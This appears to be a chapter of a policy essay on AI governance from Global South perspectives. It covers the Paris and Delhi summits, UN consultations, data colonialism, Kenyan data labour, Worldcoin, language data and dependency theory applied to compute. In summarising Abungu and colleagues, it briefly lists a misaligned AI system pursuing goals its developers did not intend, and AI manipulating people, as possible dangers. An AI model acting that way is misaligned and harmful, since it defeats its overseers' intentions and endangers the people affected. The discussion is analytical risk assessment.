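Appeals to humanity, however, are a poor guide to anyone's interests, since nearly everyone makes them. Governments at the Delhi summit of February 2026 wanted AI's benefits "shared by humanity", according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a fierce critique of that summit, also demands a future that belongs to humanity and not to corporations. Hobson and Corry accept that every idea of a global interest comes from a particular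 political position. A better guide is whether the people whom a government or company claims to protect can object and change the decision.

### The crowding-out claim

Critics also complain that attention to catastrophe pushes out concern for harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance, biased systems and job loss. In a submission to the UN, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked governments to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at past summits and deal with existing and emerging harms, especially in the Global South.

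Few people would dispute that officials have limited time, or that catastrophic risk took up a lot of it at the 2023 summit. It is harder to show that they would otherwise have spent that time on surveillance or bias. They might instead have promoted their own AI industries or worked on something unrelated to AI.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online experiments in 2025 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more overall. This is evidence against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out concern about immediate harms, at least among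 newspaper readers in two rich countries. Ministries may be different, because officials have limited time to attend meetings on both.

### From Paris to Delhi

The AI summits give some evidence about whether governments' focus on frontier risk has kept present harms off the agenda. Frontier risk moved down the summit agenda after 2024, and present harms should then have moved up if that focus had been keeping them out.

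France and India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Bot Populi, the participants called for less inequality in AI, a central role for the UN and more capacity-building, the UN's term for help with skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance. They only "noted" the voluntary safety commitments that companies had made. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked excessive regulation at the summit.

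A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, and that it brought a $200 billion boost in investment. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) listed the United States and Britain among the supporters, although both had refused to sign in Paris.

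The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, nine days before the participants met. It has seven pillars, which India called chakras, and each has at least one voluntary initiative.

| Pillar | Voluntary initiatives in the draft |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
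| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying and scaling up successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
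| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The draft does not contain the word "safety". In the closest pillar, on secure and trusted AI, the drafters recognise the importance of security, technical solutions, policies that enable innovation and "industry-led voluntary measures". Bot Populi found that last phrase in the adopted declaration too. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies also made two voluntary commitments in Delhi, one of them to share evidence of how people use AI.

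The draft also omits surveillance, discrimination and privacy, and it addresses job loss only indirectly, through the plans for reskilling. Access, adoption and growth took up most of the space that frontier risk had occupied. Two summits are a small sample, and each host chose its own theme, but the sequence fits poorly with the idea that attention to catastrophic risk was the main obstacle to work on present harms.

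The same pressures may have weakened the treatment of both subjects. The US administration opposed regulation in general, companies were racing to sell AI products, and the hosts wanted investment. Bot Populi adds that Washington had at one point threatened India with 50 per cent tariffs and pressed it to give up digital service taxes and rules on where companies store data. A government in that position has reason to avoid any rule that would bind American companies, whether the rule concerns bioweapons or biased hiring software.

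*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an industry newsletter's report, presents the Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. A Southern civil society essay published by Bot Populi criticizes the summit as prestige diplomacy "geared to ruffle no feathers". It argues that India could have built a coalition around digital sovereignty but settled for a deal with American technology companies. The essay calls for a precautionary approach, corporate accountability under human rights law and a binding global agreement.

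On 18 February, more than 40 researchers, activists and policy practitioners held their own meeting in Delhi. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*, which builds on their discussions, criticises AI governance for addressing harmful uses of AI but mostly not the conditions under which it is produced. It proposes "baselines", which are conditions all AI development should meet, and "redlines", which mark breaches of those conditions.

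These groups found the earlier safety agenda too narrow and too dependent on companies' promises, and they criticised the Delhi summit for relying on such promises again. Their position does not fit the view that the North worries about safety while the South wants access.

### What people told the UN

The UN asked a much larger group about its priorities in the months before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), an announcement by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies.

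Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. This makes it hard to dismiss the demand for safety as a northern preference. But ITU's announcement gives no percentages and does not break the groups down by region, so it does not show how African or Asian civil society voted.

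The UN's form listed seven themes and let respondents choose up to four, so the ranking probably reflects how often people picked a theme, not how strongly they felt about it. The safety option, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", would suit someone worried about chatbots that harm children as well as someone worried about losing control of a frontier model. Respondents could also choose both safety and capacity-building. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, asked for finance and a roadmap for national capacity-building (GSA, 2026).

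Governments have an obvious reason to favour capacity-building, since they would receive much of the money. Some also have a reason to avoid other subjects, because they run the surveillance systems their citizens complain about. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, points out that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their joint statement at the Dialogue. Japan did not mention them either, while Uruguay, like the EU and Australia, called for AI grounded in human rights law.

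Aneja and Gupta observe that participants in Geneva largely did not discuss military AI and domestic surveillance. They partly blame the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, which leaves little room to ask who profits from it or whether it works. Frontier risk did not dominate this meeting, so it cannot easily explain the gaps.

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET), lists four areas where the Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children) and international cooperation. Safety had no heading of its own, although most groups outside government had put it first.

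### The case for caring about frontier AI

Researchers concerned with the Global South itself have made the fullest case for keeping frontier risk a high priority. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that these countries are more exposed to the harm, have less capacity to respond and will lose if they leave the subject to others. Abungu and Iradukunda have both worked with the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi.

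By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

- Companies in rich countries could automate the IT services and telemarketing that they now buy from poorer ones. Better robots could later do the same to factory work, and cheap labour would cease to be an advantage.
- Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons from foreign backers, by smuggling, or by adapting commercial products. Outside powers already stand accused of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan.
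- Repressive governments could set AI agents to watch their opponents continuously, in countries where privacy laws are weak and courts are open to pressure.
- AI systems could manipulate people more easily where trust in technology is high and many adults have had little schooling.
- Models that developers train mainly on Western data could push other cultures aside.
- A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could kill very large numbers of people.

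Five of these six dangers are larger versions of harms that people already report, so there is less need to choose between addressing present and future risks. A data protection authority that learns to investigate facial recognition today will be better prepared for AI agents that track dissidents. For the sixth, mass death, Abungu and colleagues appeal mainly to justice. They consider it particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die from a technology that others built and mostly profited from.

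They also doubt that governments can protect their people alone. Users can get round a ban on an online model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may be in another country. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society, and attributed this to a lack of money and expertise and to many other priorities. But Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts, so their account was too bleak. Their explanation still matters for the claim that frontier risk crowds out work on present harms, because a regulator with no AI specialists has no such work to displace.

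The argument about culture is another reason for countries to take part in safety research. Developers commonly adjust a model by having people rate its answers or by writing principles for it to follow. Both methods are meant to align the model with human values, but the raters and writers bring their own values to the work. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that compared the cultural values in the answers of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer model's answers were far more secular, and the researchers attributed the differences to training on human ratings. A government that leaves this work to others may therefore end up with systems that are safe by someone else's standards. Choosing the raters is a practical form of Hobson and Corry's question about who defines humanity.

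Abungu and colleagues recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that cover it, and coalitions to put pressure on leading companies and Western governments. They want countries to use the leverage they have but do not identify any that would make a company change its plans. Their argument about manipulation is also weak because it relies on surveys of trust in AI and on a link between education and belief in scientific misinformation, neither of which measures how easily an AI system can manipulate someone. A postcolonial reader may dislike the emphasis on corrupt courts and poorly educated citizens, which resembles colonial descriptions of the same countries.

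A country's exposure to a risk is not enough to determine its priority either. A government may be unable to reduce a serious risk, in which case it could do more good by working on another. Abungu and colleagues respond that countries acting together can reduce risks that none could reduce alone, and that they should start while companies are still developing the technology.

### A health ministry with one budget line

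Suppose a health ministry can afford either to connect more clinics to the internet or to test an AI model that nurses use to decide which patients to send to hospital. Connectivity is a real constraint, as ITU estimates that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

The ministry has 200 clinics online, and each sees 2,000 relevant patients a year. It can afford either to connect 100 more clinics or to test the model for a year in the country's main languages. Assume that connecting a clinic prevents five serious mistakes per 1,000 patients, after subtracting any the model causes. Connecting 100 clinics would then prevent 1,000 mistakes a year. Assume also that the model causes two serious mistakes per 1,000 patients and that testing would let the ministry eliminate half of those. Testing would then prevent 400 mistakes a year across the 200 clinics already online.

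On these figures, the ministry should connect clinics first. But testing becomes more valuable as more clinics use the model. With 500 clinics online, testing would also prevent 1,000 mistakes a year, and with more than 500 it would be the better purchase. The ministry therefore has to decide when to start testing, rather than rank the two permanently.

Nobody will know the model's error rate in local languages until someone tests it, which leaves a gap in the calculation. If the rate were much higher than two per 1,000, connecting more clinics to the model could do harm. A trial in a few clinics would be worth paying for before the ministry commits the rest of the money.

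The ministry may not have to pay for all the testing. Neighbouring countries that share a language can share test results, but not a clinic's connection. The ministry could also refuse to buy the model unless the developer pays for an independent test. Someone who compares only the two budget items would miss this option, because the budget is based on the assumption that the ministry pays to check a company's product.

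Testing the model on nurses' questions would not reduce the risk that a different model helps someone make a pathogen. The ministry could not reduce that risk much even by spending its whole budget. The country's diplomats might reduce it slightly by joining a coalition that demands testing before release, and they could do so without taking money from the clinics.

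## Data colonialism

To build an AI model that can help nurses in Luo or Kikuyu, developers need text and speech in those languages. Some scholars argue that the way technology companies collect such material, along with records of much else that people do, continues colonialism. They call this data colonialism and mean the term literally.

### Coloniality

The theory draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who around 1990 distinguished colonialism from coloniality. Colonialism is direct rule by a foreign power, which ended in most of Latin America two centuries ago. Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that colonisers set up and that outlasted independence. Quijano's main example was race. Colonisers in the Americas classified people as Indians, blacks or whites, gave each group different work and mostly reserved wages for whites. The independent republics eventually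 abolished slavery but kept much of the racial hierarchy.

According to *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), Quijano saw coloniality in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. On knowledge, he made the familiar postcolonial point that Europeans treated their own ideas as universal.

Here too, scholars have to show case by case how a colonial pattern persisted. This is sometimes easy, as in Kenya, where British rule made English the language of government and higher schooling, independent governments kept it, and American companies now hire Kenyans to label English text.

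### The argument in four premises

Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, set out the theory in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and *Data Grab* (2024). They define data colonialism as an emerging order for appropriating human life so that data can flow from it continuously for profit. In their account, companies arrange activities such as a chat, a purchase or a delivery shift so that they leave usable records. These companies include device makers, platforms and data brokers, as well as firms in fields such as logistics that depend on data about workers and customers.

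Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies treat data about people as free for the taking.
2. They take it on terms that people cannot negotiate.
3. The value gathers with the companies, far from most of the people the data describes.
4. A civilising story makes the taking look like a benefit to those people.

Couldry and Mejias conclude that the companies are doing what colonial powers did. They see this as a new stage of colonialism that may prepare the way for a new kind of capitalism, much as the first stage helped finance industry.

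In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), Couldry and Mejias object to the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil exists before anyone drills for it, but data exists only once somebody has designed the device, form and categories used to collect it. The slogan makes a business decision look like a fact of nature. The legal scholar Julie Cohen draws a parallel with *terra nullius*, the doctrine under which Europeans treated inhabited land as ownerless.

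Arun (2025), in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, thinks that Couldry and Mejias's description of data as extracted can mislead, because it suggests that data has a raw form. She thinks much of the harm comes from how datasets classify people. She writes that recording data is more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than like stealing a community's land or oil.

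To illustrate the second premise, Couldry and Mejias use the *Requerimiento*, which Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous people from 1513, in a language the listeners did not understand. It ordered them to accept the Crown and the Church or face war and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias compare it to the terms and conditions that people accept with one click. The parallel is vivid but weak, since someone who refuses the terms loses only the use of an app. They made a better case to D'Alton, who interviewed them for the *LSE Review of Books*, when they described a market with a handful of buyers. A user who dislikes the terms has few alternatives. Arun adds that the law supports this arrangement, because contracts and trade secrets let companies keep exclusive control of what they collect. Scholars of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) make a similar point about treaties.

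The third premise does not depend on companies selling data. Couldry and Mejias told D'Alton that much of the data is worth more when companies use it themselves, and that expected future uses also raise share prices. The premise is therefore plausible, but it is hard to measure because companies do not report what they earn from one country's data.

The stories in the fourth premise are about convenience, connection and scientific progress. Facebook's Free Basics, for example, gave people in poorer countries free access to a small set of websites, including Facebook. India's telecoms regulator blocked it in 2016. Marc Andreessen, a Facebook director, responded on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for Indians, then deleted the post and apologised.

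All four premises could be true of ordinary capitalism, so Couldry and Mejias need a further step to reach colonialism. *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* (Mejias, 2019) takes that step by defining colonialism by its historical function, dispossession, rather than its form. This definition is too broad. English landowners who enclosed common land also dispossessed people and called it improvement, but few historians would describe that as colonialism. Couldry and Mejias could narrow the definition by adding the ranking of peoples and their knowledge that Quijano describes. They refer to this ranking, but most of their argument concerns the taking of a resource.

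### Surveillance capitalism and digital colonialism

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to customers who want to influence that behaviour. Zuboff regards this as a recent and deviant form of capitalism that democratic governments could rein in. Couldry and Mejias think the problem extends well beyond a few rogue companies and goes back 500 years, so reforming those companies would leave most of it in place.

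*Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019) examines ownership, with South Africa as its central case. Michael Kwet argues that American multinationals control software, hardware and network connections in the Global South, and that this control produces economic and political domination. In a later essay of the same title, he reports that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments. He also explains how users lose the freedom to inspect and change open-source software when it runs as a cloud service on the provider's machines.

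Kwet would object to a South African school adopting a Microsoft system even if it collected no data about pupils, because an American company would control what the school depends on. If the school instead used a local firm's open-source system, and the firm built its business on pupils' records, Kwet would have less to object to, but Couldry and Mejias would see data colonialism. Zuboff's theory would apply only if somebody used the records to predict or steer the pupils' behaviour.

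Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, criticise Kwet for saying little about knowledge and about China's technology companies, but they acknowledge that he had already argued in 2021 that American technology companies have more power worldwide than Chinese ones. He based this partly on shares of profits, such as an American share of 76 per cent in software and IT services against China's 10 per cent. Kwet's theory has one clear advantage, which is that it identifies a coloniser and a colonised territory, as the ordinary meaning of "colonialism" requires.

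### From collecting data to using it

*Decolonial AI* extends the discussion from data collection to what people build with the data. In it, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for colonial patterns in how AI systems allocate resources, organise labour and affect politics. Their examples include government systems such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme, Kenya's Huduma Namba and a New Zealand programme that used predictions to target welfare interventions at Māori children.

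Mohamed and colleagues are particularly interested in beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. Some organisations practise "ethics dumping", holding such trials in countries with weak safeguards because the law at home would forbid them. The paper's main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. It says the company tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates only partly support this, because Kenya voted in August 2017, after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election.

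The paper by Mohamed and colleagues proposes three tactics. Developers should question their assumptions during their technical work, not leave ethics to a later review. Researchers in the centres of power should learn from people outside them, which the paper calls reverse tutelage. And developers should build political communities with the people their systems affect, for example by designing the systems together. A company could adopt all three without giving up any data, and Couldry and Mejias note that the paper aims to reform AI practice, not the wider order. But a hospital or ministry could use these tactics next year, without waiting for the whole economy to be transformed.

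### Data workers in Nairobi

Labelling means adding the information a model learns from, for example by marking a passage of text as a threat. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label text for a filter for abusive content. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50. Later that year Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, cited the low pay as one of the global concerns that the Bletchley summit would leave out.

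On those figures, the workers, whose job included reading descriptions of child sexual abuse, received between 11 and 16 cents of each dollar of Sama's fee. Sama replied that they could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the fee also covered premises, managers and quality checks. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour, so the pay was near the bottom of the local range for office work.

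The court cases mostly concern a related job, moderating content for Facebook, which involves deciding which posts to remove. Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo) notes that Sama's workers were also training the platforms' algorithms. One of the moderators Hellerstein (2023) interviewed for *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* had taught science to university students.

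Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 others brought a case the next year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and the parties spent more than two years on that question before the Court of Appeal rejected the argument in September 2024. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a further suit in which 30 people are seeking an average of 120 million shillings each. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

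The work is also insecure, so people in Nairobi can suffer from losing these jobs as well as from doing them. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported in April that Sama issued redundancy notices after failing to persuade Meta to stay.

Data labour fits the core theory of data colonialism poorly, because labellers are paid for their work and are not the people the data describes. An economist could describe the case as outsourcing to a low-wage country, much like garment manufacturing. Mohamed and colleagues better explain what is colonial about it by connecting the location of such work to the inequalities and weak labour protection that colonial rule left behind. Arun adds that Kenyans helped make ChatGPT less violent and racist in the world's dominant languages, while it was unlikely to be proficient in their own. Her point is stronger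 for Kenya's smaller languages than for Swahili, which leading models now handle fairly well.

### Iris scans for tokens

Worldcoin, which renamed itself World in 2024, scans people's irises to give them digital proof that they are human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. When it launched in July 2023, Kenyans queued at Nairobi shopping centres to exchange a scan for cryptocurrency worth about $50. Roughly 350,000 people in the country had signed up when the government suspended the scans in early August.

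The case fits three of the four premises well. The people in the queue could not negotiate, and many did not know what the company would do with their scans. Any lasting value would go to a company based abroad. The founders also told a civilising story by presenting the project as a step towards universal basic income. The first premise fits badly because the company paid, although $50 puts more pressure on someone without work in Nairobi than on a software engineer in California.

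In May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that the company had broken the Data Protection Act of 2019. The company had not properly assessed the risks beforehand, and the judge held that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was not valid. She gave the company seven days to delete the data. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, had brought the case.

Spain's data protection authority also stopped the scans, in March 2024, seven months after Kenya did. Europeans had queued for tokens too, so the company's methods were not limited to former colonies. Kenya's earlier action also shows that it had laws and institutions that could stop the company.

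### Languages as training data

Developers of language models need large amounts of text and speech, which are scarce in most African and indigenous languages. As a result, Okolo and Raji write, countries of the Global Majority usually adopt systems that were trained on Western data and work badly in local conditions. Objecting that companies ignore a language is almost the opposite of objecting that they extract data from it, but people can consistently object to both if they want inclusion on terms they have agreed to.

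Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, sets its own conditions for the use of the language data it collects. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of recordings, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech recognition. It regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner, and keeps the data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Outsiders who want access have to show that their project will benefit Māori. Arun cites the project as a hopeful example from *Data Grab*, because Māori recorded and defined their culture on their own terms.

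The licence binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours of Māori. Te Hiku criticised this as another case of colonisation, but its licence did not cover recordings that other people had put online.

Many African researchers relied on JW300, a collection of parallel texts in more than 300 languages taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The organisation, an American religious body, held the rights to what was one of the largest collections of text in many African languages. When it refused permission, copyright law forced the researchers to stop using the collection. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria have since helped to draft the Nwulite Obodo licence, under which users in developing countries get easy access to African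 language data and others are asked to give something back.

### Does the word "colonialism" fit?

Historical colonialism meant conquest, slavery and mass death, whereas tracking people's phones does not conquer their country. In a talk at Harvard, Couldry and Mejias (2019) agreed that data colonialism does not match that violence. They also argue that colonisers always used several methods and relied less on physical force once their rule was secure. But those later methods, such as laws and censuses, worked because conquest had come first. No equivalent conquest preceded Facebook, except in countries that the older conquest still shapes. Halpern therefore recommends tracing how particular colonial institutions and archives influence present-day systems, and warns against broad comparisons between empires and platforms.

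Data also differs from land in that it can be copied without depriving anyone of the original. Te Hiku still had all its recordings after OpenAI trained Whisper, but it may have lost the power to set conditions on their use and some of the market for Māori speech tools. An iris scan involves a more serious loss because a person cannot change their irises if the data leaks. With most browsing records, each person loses very little. The term "dispossession" therefore fits some kinds of data but overstates the loss for others.

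Couldry and Mejias accept that companies also collect data from people in rich countries. They say data colonialism can happen anywhere, though its effects are worse where it meets the legacy of historical colonialism. The historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, points out that more than half of Americans own a share of the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", who are partly exploited and partly beneficiaries. His objection restores a difference between North and South that Couldry and Mejias had blurred, because although people are tracked in both Ohio and Nairobi, far more of those in Ohio have a pension that rises with the companies' profits.

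Slobodian also thinks the theory neglects the local intermediaries, or compradors, through whom empires governed. Kenya's government could be a present-day example. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect sided with Meta. President William Ruto said in December 2024 that his government was changing the law so that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again.

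Couldry and Mejias treat China and the West as the two poles of data colonialism. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology* criticises their theory as essentialist, particularly about China, on the grounds that it neglects the historical and material conditions in which datafication developed. A theory that covers the Chinese state, an American platform and a Kenyan ministry has to explain what makes all three colonial, and the function of dispossession is too general to do that.

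Finally, users get something in return. Slobodian complains that writers on data colonialism often ignore the pleasure people take in their phones, and Couldry and Mejias told D'Alton that they themselves may benefit from the system. People can gain from an exchange and still receive an unfair share, so these benefits do not refute Couldry and Mejias's argument. But Couldry and Mejias do have to show how companies and users divide the gains, and they have not estimated this for any country.

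### Training data as a sovereign resource

The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, turned these complaints into a policy demand at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists seven priorities, the first of which is to strengthen the governance of training data, including by "categorising such data as a sovereign resource". Developing countries would control how others mine their national data and benefit fairly from its use. The proposal is related to the "Data for Development" idea that the Group of 77 promotes at the UN.

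The wording recalls the 1962 UN resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which newly independent states used to justify taking over foreign-owned mines and oilfields. It also depends on the comparison between data and minerals that Couldry and Mejias reject.

The best reason for giving states control over data is bargaining power. One person's records are worth almost nothing to a developer, but a government could negotiate over broadcast archives or the health records of millions of people. Developing countries have resisted pressure over data before. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they thought it ignored their concerns.

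Who would benefit is less clear. The South Centre mentions individuals and communities only when it discusses sharing AI's gains, and gives them no say over the data. Oil revenue goes to the treasury, and people living beside the wells often see little of it. Language makes the problem worse, because Swahili belongs to no single country and many minorities have reason to distrust their own government. One of the current cases against Meta in Kenya concerns a Tigrayan professor whom gunmen killed in Ethiopia in 2021, during the war between the federal government and Tigrayan forces. His family would gain little if the Ethiopian government owned Tigrinya language data.

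According to Slobodian, critics of digital empire rarely call for national control because authoritarian governments have gone furthest with it, and because writers influenced by Quijano expect new elites to take over the old structures. Kenya's experience supports some of this caution. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the government had rolled out Huduma Namba unlawfully because it had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The Katiba Institute brought that case, and four years later it won against Worldcoin on much the same ground. In both cases, the law protected Kenyans by giving them a right they could enforce against whoever held the data. If the law had instead made biometric data state property, the first case would have been much harder to win.

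Governments can regulate developers without owning anything themselves. They could require developers to disclose what they trained on, and let communities such as Te Hiku's enforce their licences against companies that copied the licensed material from another source. A developer might respond by leaving a small language out of its next model, so governments would do better to set these rules together, particularly for languages spoken in more than one country.

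## Dependency and the unequal distribution of computing power

Governments can make rules for AI developers, but most still rely on foreign companies for AI models and the machines to run them. In the decades after 1945, Latin American economists and sociologists studied a similar problem in industries such as copper, coffee and car manufacturing. They called it dependency, a condition in which decisions made in richer economies shape the development of a country that relies on them. Critics of AI governance now apply the idea to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

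### Dependency theory

Raúl Prebisch wrote *The Economic Development of Latin America and Its Principal Problems* (1949) at the UN's economic commission for Latin America. He began with the terms of trade, which are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. When the ratio falls, the country has to export more to buy the same machine. Economists of the time expected it to move in favour of countries that sold raw materials, because productivity was growing faster in factories than on farms and should have made manufactured goods cheaper. Prebisch used British trade records to argue that the price of raw materials had instead fallen by more than a third relative to manufactured goods between the 1870s and the 1930s.

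Prebisch's explanation focused on who kept the gains from higher productivity. In industrial countries, trade unions and large firms could turn these gains into higher wages and profits. In countries that exported raw materials, many producers competed and labour was plentiful, so higher productivity mostly lowered prices, which benefited foreign buyers. He wanted Latin American countries to build their own industries behind tariffs while continuing to trade.

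Later evidence partly supports him. In a 2010 article, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues studied the relative prices of 25 commodities over up to four centuries. They found a falling trend for 11 of them over all or part of the period and a lasting rise for none.

Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist who taught in Chile, went further in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966). He distinguished undeveloped countries, as Europe's had once been, from underdeveloped ones, whose condition he attributed to trade with richer countries. In his account, a chain ran from the mining village through the provincial town and the national capital to Europe or the United States, and at each link the stronger party took part of the surplus. Frank pointed out that regions with the closest colonial ties, such as the old sugar lands of north-east Brazil, had become some of the poorest. He argued that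 Latin American industry grew fastest when wars and the depression of the 1930s weakened its ties with the rich economies. He concluded that poor countries should break those ties.

In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and the Chilean Enzo Faletto disagreed with Frank, arguing that a country could grow, build factories and remain dependent. Foreign companies would invest in local production, but the country would still import the technology and machinery it required. They also paid more attention than Frank to domestic politics, since local business owners and officials often gained from the arrangement and defended it. Much depended on whether local owners controlled the export industry or whether it was an enclave, such as a foreign-owned mine that bought little from the surrounding economy.

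Indonesia's nickel industry is a recent example of dependency. In 2020 the government banned exports of raw ore to force companies to process it in the country. Exports of processed nickel rose several times over, but Chinese companies built and own most of the refineries.

### Core, semi-periphery and periphery

The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein turned these ideas into a theory of the world economy in *The Modern World-System* (1974). He argued that a single capitalist economy had existed since the sixteenth century and that its parts could be understood only in relation to one another. A few producers control core activities, usually with a strong state's help, and earn high profits from them. Peripheral activities have many competing producers, who earn little. A country belongs to the core or the periphery according to which kind of activity predominates there. Countries with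 a fairly even mix form the semi-periphery, selling cheap inputs to the core and more profitable goods to the periphery.

A product can move between these positions. Cotton cloth was a core product in 1800 and a peripheral one by 1950, because so many countries had learned to make it. By then the high profits had moved to other industries. The theory therefore describes change better than Frank's, but is also harder to refute, because its users can redescribe almost any success as a move into the semi-periphery.

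### From the mine to the application

Control and profit do not always coincide along the AI supply chain. Brookings (2026) describes concentrated choke points at every level, from minerals and energy to models and applications.

Miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda produce more than half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors on circuit boards. The M23 rebel group seized the mines at Rubaya in eastern Congo in 2024, and UN experts estimated that it raised about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. China has more leverage over minerals than Congo does because it processes them. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* found that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 per cent. China also produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chip. It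 banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban eleven months later. AI accounts for only a small part of the demand for most of these minerals, so Prebisch's account of countries that export raw materials applies only loosely here.

The next stage is the most profitable. The American company Nvidia leads AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct production costs in its 2025 financial year, and TSMC kept about 56 cents in 2024.

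Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for cloud computing, where customers rent machines. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of 37 cents per dollar of sales in 2024. Companies that train models are much less certain to profit. OpenAI lost roughly $5 billion that year, and competition has grown since. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), which draws on OECD data, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of active models that take in text and produce text rose from 22 to 453.

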